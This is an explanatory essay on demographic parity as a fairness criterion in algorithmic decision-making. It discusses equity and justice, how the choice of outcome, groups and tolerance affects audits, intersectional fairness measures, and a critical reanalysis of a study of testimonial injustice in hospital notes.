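# Demographic parity as a fairness criterion: equal outcome rates, equity and justice

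## What demographic parity requires, and what equality, equity and justice mean

Demographic parity is a criterion for judging whether decisions treat social groups fairly. A procedure satisfies it when every group receives the outcome in question at the same rate, as when a bank lends to the same share of its Black applicants as of its White applicants. Researchers also call it statistical parity, or independence, because the outcome is then statistically independent of group membership. It was especially influential in the early years of research on algorithmic fairness, the study of bias in decisions based on statistical models. American hiring has a related rule. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, trace the criterion's popularity there to federal guidelines of 1978, under which a company may face a discrimination claim if it hires one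 group at less than four fifths of the rate of another.

According to *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026), most measures of group fairness reduce to one of three: independence, separation and sufficiency. Measuring independence requires only the decisions and each person's group. Measuring separation or sufficiency also requires a record of who actually had the property that the decision was meant to track, such as the ability to repay a loan.

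### The definition

The outcome rate of a group is the share of its members who receive the outcome under audit. The outcome may be a benefit, such as a loan, or a harm, such as detention before trial. For two groups, demographic parity is the requirement that

P(outcome | group A) = P(outcome | group B)

where P(outcome | group A) is the probability that a member of group A receives the outcome. With more than two groups, every pair has to match. A convenient summary is the rate ratio, the lower group's outcome rate divided by the higher group's, which is 1 when parity is exact. Real data rarely give exactly 1, so auditors allow some slack. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, list two common forms: a difference between the rates that stays below some small number, and a ratio of at least 0.8.

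Demographic parity also means that the people selected have the same demographics as the population they came from. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which later work often cites for the criterion, describes it this way. A teaching example in Google's *Fairness* shows that this is equivalent to equal selection rates, even when the groups differ in size. A university considers 80 applicants from a majority group and 20 from a minority, and accepts 16 and 4 of them respectively. Each group has an acceptance rate of 20%, and the minority makes up a fifth of both the applicants and the admitted class. Learning that an applicant got in therefore tells you nothing new about which group they belong to.

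Checking demographic parity between two groups requires only the size of each group and the number of people in each who received the outcome. The formula doesn't include people's needs, their qualifications, or what happened to them or their group beforehand.

A hypothetical care programme screens 1,000 patients from group A and 1,000 from group B, which has a history of disadvantage. It admits 200 from each group.

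| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients screened | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients admitted | 200 | 200 |
| Patients who need the programme | 250 | 500 |
| Patients who need it and get in | 175 | 150 |

The outcome rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, in both group A and group B, so the rate ratio is 1 and parity holds exactly. This calculation uses only the first two rows of the table, so changing the figures in the bottom two rows would not affect the result. The table also doesn't include group B's history. The result would be the same if the programme had opened last month or if it had spent the previous twenty years turning group B's patients away.

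### Equality, equity and two kinds of justice

Four terms come up constantly in arguments over whether a result like that is good enough, and people use at least one of them in incompatible ways. In *Equality vs. Equity*, the legal scholar Martha Minow (2021) describes a cartoon that has circulated online for years. Three children of different heights are trying to watch a ball game over a fence, and there are three boxes to stand on. In the panel labeled "Equality", each child has one box. The tall child sees easily, the middle one just manages, and the small one can't see the game. In the panel labeled "Equity", the tall child stands on the ground, the middle one has one box, the small one has two, and all of them can see the game.

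Equality means giving each person the same treatment or the same share. Equity, in the cartoon's sense, means adjusting the shares to differing need or disadvantage so that people reach comparable results. The two panels show different ways to distribute the boxes, which is a matter of distributive justice, the question of who should have how much of some benefit or burden. Another way is to distribute by merit, regardless of equal shares or need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry cites Aristotle's view that if there are too few flutes to go round, the best players should have them.

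In another version of the story, the small child brought two boxes from home, and the tall child took one. The tall child owes it back, regardless of anyone's height. The debt would stand even if the small child could see the game without the box. It would also stand if a stranger provided a spare, because the tall child would still have taken the original. This is corrective justice, the duty to repair a wrong, owed by those responsible for it to those who suffered it.

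The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes corrective from distributive justice with an example in which Bill steals Alice's computer. Bill has to return it even if Alice was already richer than she deserved to be, and even if the overall distribution would be better if Charles, who is richer still, gave her one of his. If Alice had lost the computer in a boating accident, she might have a claim on an insurance scheme, but not a claim of corrective justice against anyone. Theories of repair differ on how far this reasoning extends from two people to large groups, and to institutions that outlive the people who ran them.

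Demographic parity is a standard of distributive rather than corrective justice. It concerns how something should be divided, and an outcome rate doesn't show who wronged whom. *Fairness in Recommendation* (2022), a survey of fairness in systems that suggest products, jobs or news, finds that work in that area is also mostly about distribution. It suggests that the corrective perspective may fit better where machine learning is used in criminal justice.

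Parity is also a particular kind of equality. It applies between groups, so individual patients can still get unequal shares. The care programme admits 400 patients and leaves out 1,600. Parity also equalises rates, which can require treating people unequally. If one group has lower credit scores on average, a lender who applies a single cut-off to everybody will usually lend to the groups at different rates. To equalise the rates, the lender will have to treat some applicants differently according to their group. Where the groups differ a great deal, Dwork and colleagues describe imposing parity as preferential treatment, and they offer a method for doing it that they call "fair affirmative action".

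### The objection

Andrews, Shah and Cheng (2023) object in *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice in Medical Records* that demographic parity establishes too little. They searched hospital notes for signs of testimonial injustice, the wrong of believing a speaker less because of prejudice. They write that demographic parity "does not work to reveal fairness or justice" and "solely reveals equity". In the next sentence, they say that it detects "only equality".

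The switch of words is confusing because the two statements contradict each other if "equity" has the cartoon's meaning. But when Andrews and colleagues introduce another metric elsewhere in the paper, they describe its tolerance as the amount of "deviation from equity" that they will accept, and that deviation is a gap between rates. So "equity" here means equal outcome rates, and both statements mean that a parity check shows only that the rates match.

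Most writers use "equity" differently. *Statistical Equity* (2020) treats "parity" and "equality" as synonyms and keeps "equity" for decisions that compensate for historical disadvantage. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026), a commentary on fairness in educational testing and machine learning, says that independence, separation and sufficiency all aim at equality, and contrasts this with treating people according to their individual needs. Health research makes a similar distinction. *From office to digital primary care services*, a study of who uses doctors' services, defines equal use as the same consumption at every income level, but says that defining equitable use requires a value judgement about what distribution is fair. The World Health Organization's *Health equity* page defines equity as the absence of "unfair, avoidable or remediable differences" among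 groups, and deciding which differences are "unfair" requires the same judgement. A glossary entry in openwashdata's *Health inequity* allows that in some cases the absence of a difference might also be inequitable.

The care programme looks like such a case, because group B has twice as many patients in need but the two groups get the same number of places. A reader who uses "equity" as health researchers do, and who learned that a parity check "reveals equity", would conclude that the programme was meeting need in both groups. That is nearly the opposite of what Andrews and colleagues mean. Minow thinks the two words have become weapons in political argument and no longer help much with analysis. It is hard to disagree when they can swap meanings within a paragraph, so the longer phrase "equal outcome rates" is safer.

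With the vocabulary out of the way, the objection rests on two cases in which parity holds and something is still wrong.

Demographic parity can hold even when both groups suffer a great deal of injustice, because it requires only that their rates be equal, whether both are 2% or both are 90%. Andrews and colleagues instead set an absolute standard for fairness. A patient's record is fair when it contains no unjust terms, and "true fairness" between groups would mean that both suffer no injustice, or almost none. In practice they allow some leeway, since a word such as "claims" can be used innocently. The follow-up paper *See Me, Believe Me* (Andrews, Ohannessian and Zheleva, 2024) repeats this standard and attributes it to the earlier paper. The wrong Andrews and colleagues have in mind is noncomparative, meaning that it wrongs a person however others are treated. A physician who writes,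 out of prejudice, that a patient is exaggerating wrongs that patient even if every other patient on the ward gets the same treatment. Parity can also be reached by levelling down, which makes the better-off group worse off and helps nobody.

In the other case, one group is owed more because of past bias. Andrews and colleagues appeal here to corrective justice, which holds that a marginalised group should sometimes have more opportunity than others to make up for what earlier discrimination took from it. If group B has such a claim on the care programme, giving places to 20% of each group does not satisfy it, and checking for equal rates is the wrong test. This case needs more premises than the case of shared injustice. Somebody has to show that there was a wrong, that this programme is among those responsible for it, and that extra places are the right way to repair it. But if all of that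 holds in even one instance, a programme can satisfy parity without being just.

The objection succeeds logically, because one counterexample is enough to show that a condition is not sufficient, and these are two kinds of counterexample. It is less clear how many people hold the view it refutes. Dwork and colleagues had already called parity insufficient in 2011, though for a different reason. Their examples concern which members of a group a decision-maker picks, as when a firm meets its numbers with badly chosen candidates. Andrews and colleagues' cases would remain counterexamples even if the decision-maker chose flawlessly within each group. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) criticized parity-based definitions for treating fairness as strict equality when the two are not always the same. Even *Parity Measures*, a course text that teaches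 the criterion, warns that satisfying it does not make an algorithm fair.

People can be wronged even when a fairness metric is perfectly satisfied. This objection is more serious in practice, where a metric can become a target without anyone stating why. Hertweck and colleagues remark that people who propose fairness metrics usually justify them by their mathematical properties and rarely state their moral assumptions. They also cite research showing that vendors of hiring software treat the four-fifths threshold, legally only a rule of thumb, as a hard constraint.

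The word "solely" is the more debatable part of the objection. Parity may be worth checking even if it is not enough for fairness, and its defenders have some good reasons for thinking so.

### Why people use it anyway

Simplicity is the obvious attraction. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019), which is otherwise critical, calls demographic parity a "seductively straightforward demand for fairness". Anyone who can divide can check it, and the people whom a decision affects can understand the result without taking a statistician's word for it. The same paper suggests that parity makes more sense as an ideal than as a rule, since in a fairer world, where opportunities did not depend on protected characteristics, equal rates would come about by themselves. (They would, at any rate, wherever the groups did not differ in some relevant way for innocent reasons.)

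A less obvious advantage of parity is that it does not depend on a trusted record of who deserved what. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) describes the criterion as independent of the "ground truth". In the care programme, an auditor can fill in the first two rows of the table from the screening list and the admissions list. To fill in the other two, somebody, probably a doctor, must have established which patients need the programme. If doctors had been discounting the symptoms of group B's patients, the records might show 300 of them in need when the true figure is 500, and every measure that relies on recorded need would be wrong too. The outcome rates would stay at 20%. The same source notes that discrimination is well documented in employment, housing, credit and criminal justice, and these are fields in which past records of merit or risk deserve the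 least trust. Andrews and colleagues' objection relies on the fact that parity uses no information about need, merit or history, but this also makes parity usable where that information is bad.

Parity checks are good at exposing exclusion. An institution can delete race from its data and still sort people by race, because other facts, such as where someone lives or shops, stand in for it. Computer scientists call these redundant encodings. A parity check detects their effect however it arises, because it measures only the outcomes for each group.

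Dwork and colleagues criticize demographic parity, but they also give an example of what can go wrong without it. They prefer a rule that similar individuals should get similar treatment. Suppose, to put their proportions into round numbers, that a lender advertises to 1,000 people, 100 of whom belong to a protected group. Ninety of those 100 have low credit scores, as do 90 of the other 900. The lender shows an attractive offer to people with high scores and a poorer one to people with low scores, which satisfies the rule. But a lender who wants to get rid of the protected group can replace the poorer offer with a message so hostile that it drives readers away. The lender then loses 90 of the 100 protected customers and only 90 of the 900 others, but still satisfies the rule because everyone with a low score sees the same message.

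A parity check on the attractive offer would have shown a large gap, since 10 of the 100 people in the protected group (10%) see it, compared with 810 of the 900 others (90%). It would have shown the same gap for the honest lender, whose second offer was merely worse. *Parity Measures* describes such comparisons as a first step that can reveal a possible inequity, and as particularly useful for monitoring systems already in operation, but says they do not show why a gap exists or whether it amounts to discrimination. To tell the two lenders apart, an auditor would have to read the advertisements or count a different outcome, such as how many people in each group became customers.

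## Choosing the outcome, the groups and the tolerance

An auditor checking demographic parity first has to decide which outcome to count, which groups to compare and how large a gap to accept, because the definition doesn't specify any of these. Changing any one of them can turn a pass into a fail on the same data, so two careful auditors can examine the same institution and report opposite results.

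### The outcome

Suppose a bank approves 98% of the applicants from group A and 92% of those from group B. The ratio of approval rates is 92/98, or about 0.94, which passes a test that requires at least 0.8. But the bank refuses 2% of group A and 8% of group B, so the ratio of refusal rates is 2/8, or 0.25, which fails the test even though the decisions are the same.

If an outcome is rare in both groups, the share of people without it is close to 100% in both, so the ratio of those shares is close to 1. An institution that wants to pass a ratio test can therefore count the more common outcome. A lender may do this without intending to manipulate the result, since most lenders would think of the approval rate first.

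In real data, too, the ratio can depend on whether an auditor counts an outcome or its absence. In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) searched 13 million notes from a large American health system for language that undermines a patient's credibility, such as "claims" or "poor historian". They found it in 1.09% of the notes about Black patients and 0.72% of the notes about White patients. The ratio of these rates is 0.66, a clear failure. If an auditor counts the notes without such language instead, the rates are 98.91% and 99.28%, and the ratio is 0.996.

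When the harm is common, counting its absence gives the stricter test. *Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes* cites figures from emergency departments, where the prevalence of stigmatizing language ranged from 53% for Asian and Pacific Islander patients to 81.2% for Native American patients. The ratio for the harm is 0.65, but the ratio for its absence (18.8% divided by 47%) is lower, at 0.40. An auditor who uses ratios should therefore calculate both rather than always count the harm.

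### The groups

Suppose that each group of 1,000 patients in the hypothetical care programme contains 500 women and 500 men, and that each group's 200 places went to them like this:

| Admitted | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 150 of 500 (30%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Men | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Everyone | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 400 of 2,000 (20%) |

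A woman in group B is a third as likely to receive the outcome as a woman in group A. An auditor who compares only the two groups, or only the sexes, still finds exact parity because the high and low rates cancel out in each total.

Researchers call subgroups like these intersectional. The term "intersectionality" goes back to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw in the 1980s. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) explain in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* that the idea began with the observation that racism and sexism together harm Black women by more than the sum of their separate harms.

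Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give a more extreme example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. A classifier accepts every Black man and every White woman, and rejects everybody else. In a population that divides evenly by race and sex, it accepts half of each race and half of each sex, but no Black women or White men. They call this "fairness gerrymandering", and it can happen without intent. They found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data.

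The remedy is to check the subgroups too, but the auditor has to decide where to stop. Eight yes-or-no characteristics produce 256 combinations, and if the care programme's 2,000 patients were spread evenly across them, each would contain about eight people. Even in principle, nobody can demand parity for every conceivable group, because any classifier that makes mistakes is "unfair" to the group of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues instead require parity across a large family of groups that the auditor specifies in advance.

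Even then, finding the worst-treated group can be hard. Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is equivalent to a known machine learning problem, which here means predicting the decisions from people's protected characteristics alone. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can do this efficiently in every case. In practice, however, ordinary learning methods that work well on a dataset will also work for auditing it.

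### The tolerance

An auditor can measure the gap between two groups' rates by subtracting or by dividing. For the bank, subtracting gives six percentage points for both approvals and refusals, whereas dividing gives 0.94 for approvals and 0.25 for refusals. The difference is always the same size for an outcome and its absence, and it is easy to express as a number of people, in this case six more refusals for every hundred applicants. But it can miss large relative gaps when outcomes are rare. With a tolerance of five points, a hospital could restrain 0.1% of one group and 4% of another and still pass, although the second rate is forty times the first.

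The usual tolerance for the ratio is 0.8, which comes from the four-fifths rule in American hiring. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) notes that researchers often set their slack at 0.2 to match it. *Common fairness metrics*, from the open-source auditing toolkit Fairlearn, argues that the threshold has no validity outside American employment law. That seems right, because a rule of thumb for hiring is no basis for deciding how large a gap in a hospital's medical notes is acceptable.

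The rule also does not account for chance. In Fairlearn's demonstration data, which cover 18 people in three groups, the classifier selects 3 of 4, 3 of 6 and 4 of 8. The lowest rate divided by the highest is 0.67, so the classifier fails. If one fewer person in the group of four were selected, every group would have a rate of 50%, which is exact parity.

Failures like this are common in small samples. If two groups of ten applicants have the same 50% chance of selection, the ratio of their selection rates will fall below 0.8 about 56% of the time. With two groups of 1,000, this will almost never happen. In large samples, however, an employer can pass despite a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. An employer who selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 410 of 1,000 from another passes with a ratio of 0.82, but chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in 10,000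 times.

A significance test estimates how often a gap at least as large as the one in the data would occur if the true rates were equal. It doesn't measure whether the gap is big enough to matter. Markowitz (2022), in *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, analysed 1.85 million notes from a Boston hospital and found that positive emotion words made up 2.15% of the words in notes about women and 2.13% in notes about men. With so much data, the gap is highly significant (P < 0.001), even though the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.99.

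An auditor needs to measure how large a disparity is and test whether it could be due to chance. Both require more care as the number of groups grows, because smaller subgroups have noisier rates and more subgroups mean more comparisons. At the conventional 5% level, about one in twenty comparisons will look significant even when the groups' true rates are equal. Fairlearn recommends statistical corrections for multiple comparisons.

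### Two measures for subgroups

Differential fairness, which Foulds and colleagues proposed, extends the ratio test to every combination of characteristics. It requires that, for every pair of subgroups and every possible outcome,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome | subgroup 1) / P(outcome | subgroup 2) ≤ e^ε

where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is the tolerance. Exact parity corresponds to ε = 0. The four-fifths threshold corresponds to ε = 0.2231, because e^(−0.2231) is 0.8. Instead of picking a threshold, an auditor can also report the smallest ε that a system satisfies, as a measure of how unequal it is.

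The condition covers every outcome, so nobody can pass by counting only approvals. The bank's approval rates alone would give an ε of 0.06, but its refusal rates differ by a factor of four, so its ε is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. In the care programme, the highest subgroup rate is three times the lowest, which gives an ε of 1.10.

Foulds and colleagues also proved that a system which satisfies differential fairness for the subgroups satisfies it for race alone and for sex alone, with the same or a smaller ε. This is because the rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for the subgroups of women, so it can't be higher than the highest or lower than the lowest. The converse is false. In the care programme, ε is 0 by group and 0 by sex, but 1.10 for the two combined.

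One of their worked examples shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. In an invented set of university admissions, ε is 0.23 by gender, 0.87 by race and 1.51 for combinations of the two. The 1.51 comes from rejections, where the university rejected 6 of 87 applicants in the most favoured subgroup and 25 of 80 in the least favoured. For acceptances alone, ε would be 0.30.

Kearns and colleagues' measure, subgroup fairness, works differently. For each group, the auditor takes the gap between that group's outcome rate and the rate for the whole population, and multiplies it by the group's share of the population:

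(share of the population) × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

where γ (gamma) is the tolerance. In the care programme, every subgroup is a quarter of the population and sits ten points away from the overall rate of 20%, so each scores 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025.

Multiplying each gap by the group's share of patients makes small groups count for less. Suppose the programme admitted nobody from a group that makes up 1% of its patients. The score would be 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. A group that makes up half of the patients and is one percentage point from the average scores 0.005, which is more than twice as bad on this measure. Foulds and colleagues object that this gives the least protection to minorities, who are often the people most in need of it. Kearns and colleagues reply, in effect, that the weighting is needed for reliability, since nobody can estimate the rate of a tiny group accurately.

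*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes differential fairness as protecting every group regardless of size, but a tiny group can also dominate the result by chance. If a subgroup of five people contains no successful applicants, the ratio of its success rate to another group's is zero, and no finite ε satisfies the criterion. Foulds and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a small constant to each count, which pulls extreme rates in small groups towards the middle.

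### Testimonial injustice in medical notes

Andrews and colleagues, who object to demographic parity, applied it, along with differential fairness and subgroup fairness, to the same hospital records. The three criteria gave very different results.

They looked for a harm that the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice. In one of her examples, described in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, a White police officer stops a Black driver and asks whether the car is his. The driver truthfully says it is, and the officer disbelieves him out of racial prejudice. Doubt alone is not testimonial injustice, because a known liar may deserve to be doubted. *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* notes that doctors, too, may have good reasons to disregard part of what a patient tells them. A word search can find signs of doubt, but it can't establish that prejudice caused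 the doubt.

The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Andrews and colleagues kept the patients whom the hospital had recorded as White, Black, Asian or Latino, and searched their notes for words from four lists:

| List | Examples | What the words suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | "complains", "says", "tells me" | The physician reports a statement without endorsing it |
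| Judgment | "apparently", "claims", "insists" | The physician doubts the patient |
| Negative | "combative", "defensive", "exaggerate" | The patient is resistant or difficult |
| Stigmatizing | "user", "faking", "cheat" | The patient fits a stereotype |

They took the first two lists from *Testimonial Injustice* (2021), an earlier study of clinic notes, and the stigmatizing words from *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022). For each patient, they counted the words from a list and divided by the patient's number of records, so that a long stay alone would not produce a high score.

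To allow for innocent uses, they set a cut-off for each list at 10% of the highest score any patient received, and counted anyone above it as having experienced testimonial injustice. They describe the 10% as arbitrary. Relying on the maximum is a further weakness, because one unusual patient can change the cut-off for everybody. If the highest score is 30 words per record, the cut-off is 3. Without that patient, the next highest score might be 10, and the cut-off would drop to 1.

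For demographic parity, they required a ratio above 0.8 and compared the sexes, then the races. They report no violations on any of the four lists. For differential fairness and subgroup fairness, they divided the patients into eight subgroups by race and sex, which gave 28 pairs per list and 112 comparisons in total. Differential fairness failed in 110 of these and subgroup fairness in 69.

Andrews and colleagues conclude that an auditor who looks at race or sex alone can miss injustice, and that practitioners should not use single-characteristic metrics to detect it. But there is a problem if this conclusion rests on the contrast between no violations and 110.

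### Subgroups or tolerance?

The test of differential fairness differed from the parity test in the division into subgroups and in the tolerance. Andrews and colleagues set ε at 0.01 for differential fairness, which requires a ratio of at least 0.99, so rates of 20% and 20.3% would fail. Their parity test allowed any ratio above 0.8, which is an ε of about 0.22.

Hardly anything passes a test that strict. Foulds and colleagues trained classifiers with a target of ε = 0, but even by the more lenient of their two ways of counting, the results had an ε of 0.43 on census data and 0.18 on data about criminal reoffending. Andrews and colleagues credit part of their result to the narrower range that differential fairness let them set, but a parity test can also use a narrow range, and they didn't try that.

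The paper's appendix allows a rough check of how much each change contributed. It gives the total of patients' scores in each subgroup, for each list. Dividing a total by the number of patients the paper lists for that subgroup gives an average score, for example 0.105 evidential words per record for Latina women and 0.055 for Asian men. The study's outcome was the share of patients above the cut-off, but these averages track its findings closely. On all four lists, the races with the highest and lowest averages are the ones the paper names as most and least affected.

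Applying both tolerances to the averages, with and without subgroups, gives this:

| | Fail at a ratio of 0.8 | Fail at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Race alone and sex alone (28 comparisons) | 9 (32%) | 27 (96%) |
| Race and sex combined (112 comparisons) | 41 (37%) | 107 (96%) |

The stricter tolerance makes nearly everything fail, whether or not the auditor looks at subgroups. At a fixed tolerance, analyzing subgroups barely changes the share of failures. On these figures, an auditor could have come close to the study's headline result without any intersectional analysis, by comparing Black patients with White patients and men with women at ε = 0.01.

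For evidential words, the disparity is still substantially wider among subgroups. The lowest average divided by the highest is 0.72 among the four races and 0.52 among the eight subgroups. Some of that difference may be noise, since the paper's table includes only 690 Asian men and 662 Latina women. For stigmatizing words, by far the most frequent kind, the ratio hardly changes, from 0.82 to 0.80. The general case for checking subgroups doesn't depend on this study, because the example of Kearns and colleagues shows that parity by race and by sex can conceal any amount of disparity between subgroups. But the hospital data don't show that this happened here on anything like the scale that 110 violations suggest.

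The top left of the table is puzzling because the paper reports that no single-characteristic comparison failed at 0.8, but nine fail on the averages. The choice of outcome may explain this. Andrews and colleagues define parity as an equal chance of a "positive outcome" but don't state whether that meant exceeding the cut-off or staying below it. If they counted the patients below it, and few patients exceeded it, every ratio would have been close to 1 for the same reason as with the bank's approvals. The paper doesn't contain enough detail to settle this.

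The result for subgroup fairness is weaker still, because of how they chose γ. For each list, they set it at 95% of the largest score that any group received. The group with the largest score always exceeds that threshold, so every list was certain to have at least one violation, even at a hospital with trivial disparities. It is also unclear how they counted 112 comparisons for this measure, since subgroup fairness compares each group with the whole population, which gives 32 comparisons for eight groups and four lists.

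Some of the other numbers are hard to reconcile. The paper reports 32,864 patients after exclusions, but the eight subgroups in its table add up to 43,184. Andrews and colleagues merged records by patient and diagnosis, so a patient with two diagnoses may appear twice. This might explain the difference, but the appendix doesn't settle it because it gives word totals rather than patient counts. The appendix also lists about 10.9 million records, whereas Markowitz found 1.85 million usable notes in the same database.

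The worst-off group also changed with the sample. By differential fairness, White patients were worst off in the full dataset, which Andrews and colleagues suggest may be because the database has so many more records for them. When they drew a random sample of 500 records from each subgroup, Black women were worst off overall. A rate shouldn't depend on group size, so if the outcome was a share of each group, sampling should have changed it only by chance. A reversal this large suggests either a lot of noise or that raw totals were used somewhere in the calculation.

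They ran no significance tests and list them as future work. With 112 comparisons, five or six would look significant at the 5% level even if physicians wrote about every subgroup the same way. The hospital's notes may still have contained testimonial injustice, and other research gives good reason to think that such notes often do.

### What other studies of medical language found

Markowitz studied the intersection of race and sex in clinical records a year before Andrews and colleagues, who used the same database and wrote that nobody had previously studied it. Markowitz counted six kinds of language, including emotion words, words for parts of the body, and words that suggest someone is working through a problem, such as "perhaps". His models accounted for the patient, the hospital stay, the diagnosis and the physician, so that a doctor with an unusual writing style or a ward full of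 unusual cases would not distort the comparison.

He then tested whether race and sex had a joint effect beyond their separate ones, which is the question that an intersectional audit is really asking. On two of the six measures they did. Physicians used the most "working through" language about Black women, significantly more than about every other group except Asian men, and the fewest positive emotion words. On the other four measures he found no significant joint effect. This is a more modest picture than 110 violations out of 112, though Markowitz was counting different words, and it is unclear whether more "perhaps" in a patient's notes is bad for the patient. (He argues that it reflects unfamiliarity rather than extra care.)

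The earlier clinic study, *Testimonial Injustice*, also compared notes about women and men. It found no difference in their use of judgment words or evidentials, the two lists that Andrews and colleagues later borrowed. The odds that a note put the patient's words in quotation marks were 22% higher for women.

Evidentials are troublesome to count. According to *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, medical writers have used "denies" and "complains" to describe symptoms for nearly 200 years, and trainees pick the words up as part of the professional style. The study found language of doubt in most of the 54,936 hospital admission notes it covered, so its presence in any one note can't be much evidence of prejudice. But after adjustment for other factors, such language was more common in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients, and that difference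 is harder to attribute to professional habit.

Beach and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2021 study, dropped evidentials and quotation marks from their 2025 analysis because clinicians often use them without expressing doubt. They also stopped relying on a plain word search. "He insists he has stopped drinking" casts doubt on a patient, while "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" only makes him sound demanding. Andrews and colleagues, who searched for exact matches, would have counted both sentences. For the 2025 analysis, at least two reviewers read each of 2,337 excerpts and marked whether the wording cast doubt on the patient, and the researchers trained a language model on the results.

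With this narrower outcome, only 0.82% of notes undermined a patient's credibility. The odds were 55% higher for notes about Black patients than for notes about White patients. Some of that gap reflected differences in factors such as age, insurance, diagnoses and hospital department, but after adjusting for them Beach and colleagues still found odds 29% higher. Notes about Asian patients had odds 15% lower than notes about White patients, and there was no clear difference for Hispanic patients. Parity compares raw rates, so an adjusted figure is not a parity measure. It measures how much of the gap remains between patients who are alike in the recorded respects.

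The measured prevalence of "stigmatizing language" depends heavily on what researchers count. Himmelstein and colleagues found it in 2.5% of 48,651 admission notes, while *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that put the figure between 42.8% and 59.1%, depending on the type of note. These can't be measurements of the same thing. It is more careful to report results under more than one definition, as *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* does. Its researchers counted stigmatizing language with and without misgendering, and found a higher rate for gender-expansive patients either way.

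The definition can also affect which group appears to be worse off. Most of the recent American studies found a disparity in the same direction as Beach and colleagues did. For example, *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* (Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues, 2025) examined the notes of 18,646 patients admitted to give birth and found 22% higher odds of stigmatizing language for Black patients than for White patients.

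But Gogia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, found a different pattern in New York City's public hospitals. They searched the notes of 851,130 patients for nine terms, among them "combative", "belligerent" and "unmotivated". At least one term appeared in the notes of 4.7% of White patients, 4.1% of Black patients and 2.1% of Hispanic patients. White patients still had the highest odds of being described with one of these terms after the researchers adjusted for illness, homelessness, substance use and other factors.

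The hospitals and their patients differ from those in the other studies, which may be the whole explanation. The terms also differ. "Combative" describes how a patient behaves, whereas "claims" describes whether the physician believes the patient, so the same group need not fare worst on both. The rate also depends on whether notes or patients are counted. Gogia and colleagues found their terms in 0.6% of notes but in the records of 3.1% of patients, because a patient with many notes has more chances to be labelled. The rate was 15.9% among patients who had experienced homelessness, a group that a comparison by race and sex would not have identified.

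## When every group is treated equally badly

Andrews and colleagues raise two cases against demographic parity, the first of which is shared injustice. A hospital where 60% of patients in each group have a dismissive note in their records has a rate ratio of 1, and so does a hospital where 2% do. Choosing the groups or tolerance more carefully would not change that.

An improvement for both groups can even make a hospital fail the four-fifths threshold. If the first hospital retrains its doctors and the shares fall to 6% in group A and 3% in group B, both groups are far better off, but the ratio drops from 1 to 0.5.

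### Wrongs that need no comparison

The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished comparative from noncomparative justice in 1974. Justice is comparative when what one person is due depends on what other people can claim, and noncomparative when it depends only on facts about that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a pie. How large John's slice should be normally depends on how many others have a claim to some, but if somebody has already promised him the whole pie, that promise settles what he can claim.

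Feinberg's examples of noncomparative wrongs include undeserved punishment and derogatory judgments. A note that dismisses a patient without good reason is close to a derogatory judgment.

The two kinds of justice can conflict. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, several candidates deserve an academic honour about equally, but there are too few honours for all of them. Honouring only some of them is unjust comparatively, because the others have just as good a claim. Honouring nobody removes that injustice, but every candidate gets less than they deserve.

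A rate ratio can't detect a noncomparative wrong because multiplying both rates by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. A rate difference can't either, because it stays the same when both rates rise by the same amount. Differential fairness and subgroup fairness share this limitation because they compare a group's rate with another group's or with the average. A hospital that dismisses 60% of every subgroup therefore gets a perfect score on both. To find this kind of wrong, an auditor has to compare each rate with a fixed standard, which is zero for an outright wrong.

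Testimonial injustice requires prejudice, so it is debatable whether the hospital with 60% in both groups is committing it. Doctors who are dismissive of everybody may just be arrogant or rushed. Equal rates are some evidence for that explanation, which counts in parity's favour, but two separate prejudices could also produce them. In either case, the patients whom the doctors wrongly disbelieved have a complaint.

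### The levelling-down objection

Demographic parity overlooks harms that all groups share, but an auditor can address this by reporting another number. The bigger problem is that an institution can satisfy parity by treating one group worse. A hospital that dismisses 10% of group A and 60% of group B can reach parity by dismissing 60% of group A as well, which helps nobody in group B.

Derek Parfit based a general argument against valuing equality for its own sake on this. Suppose some people are blind, others can see, and there is no way to give anyone sight. Blinding everyone who can see would remove the inequality. People who think inequality is bad in itself seem committed to saying that this would be better in at least one respect, even if it would be terrible overall. Many readers find that absurd, as Parfit intended.

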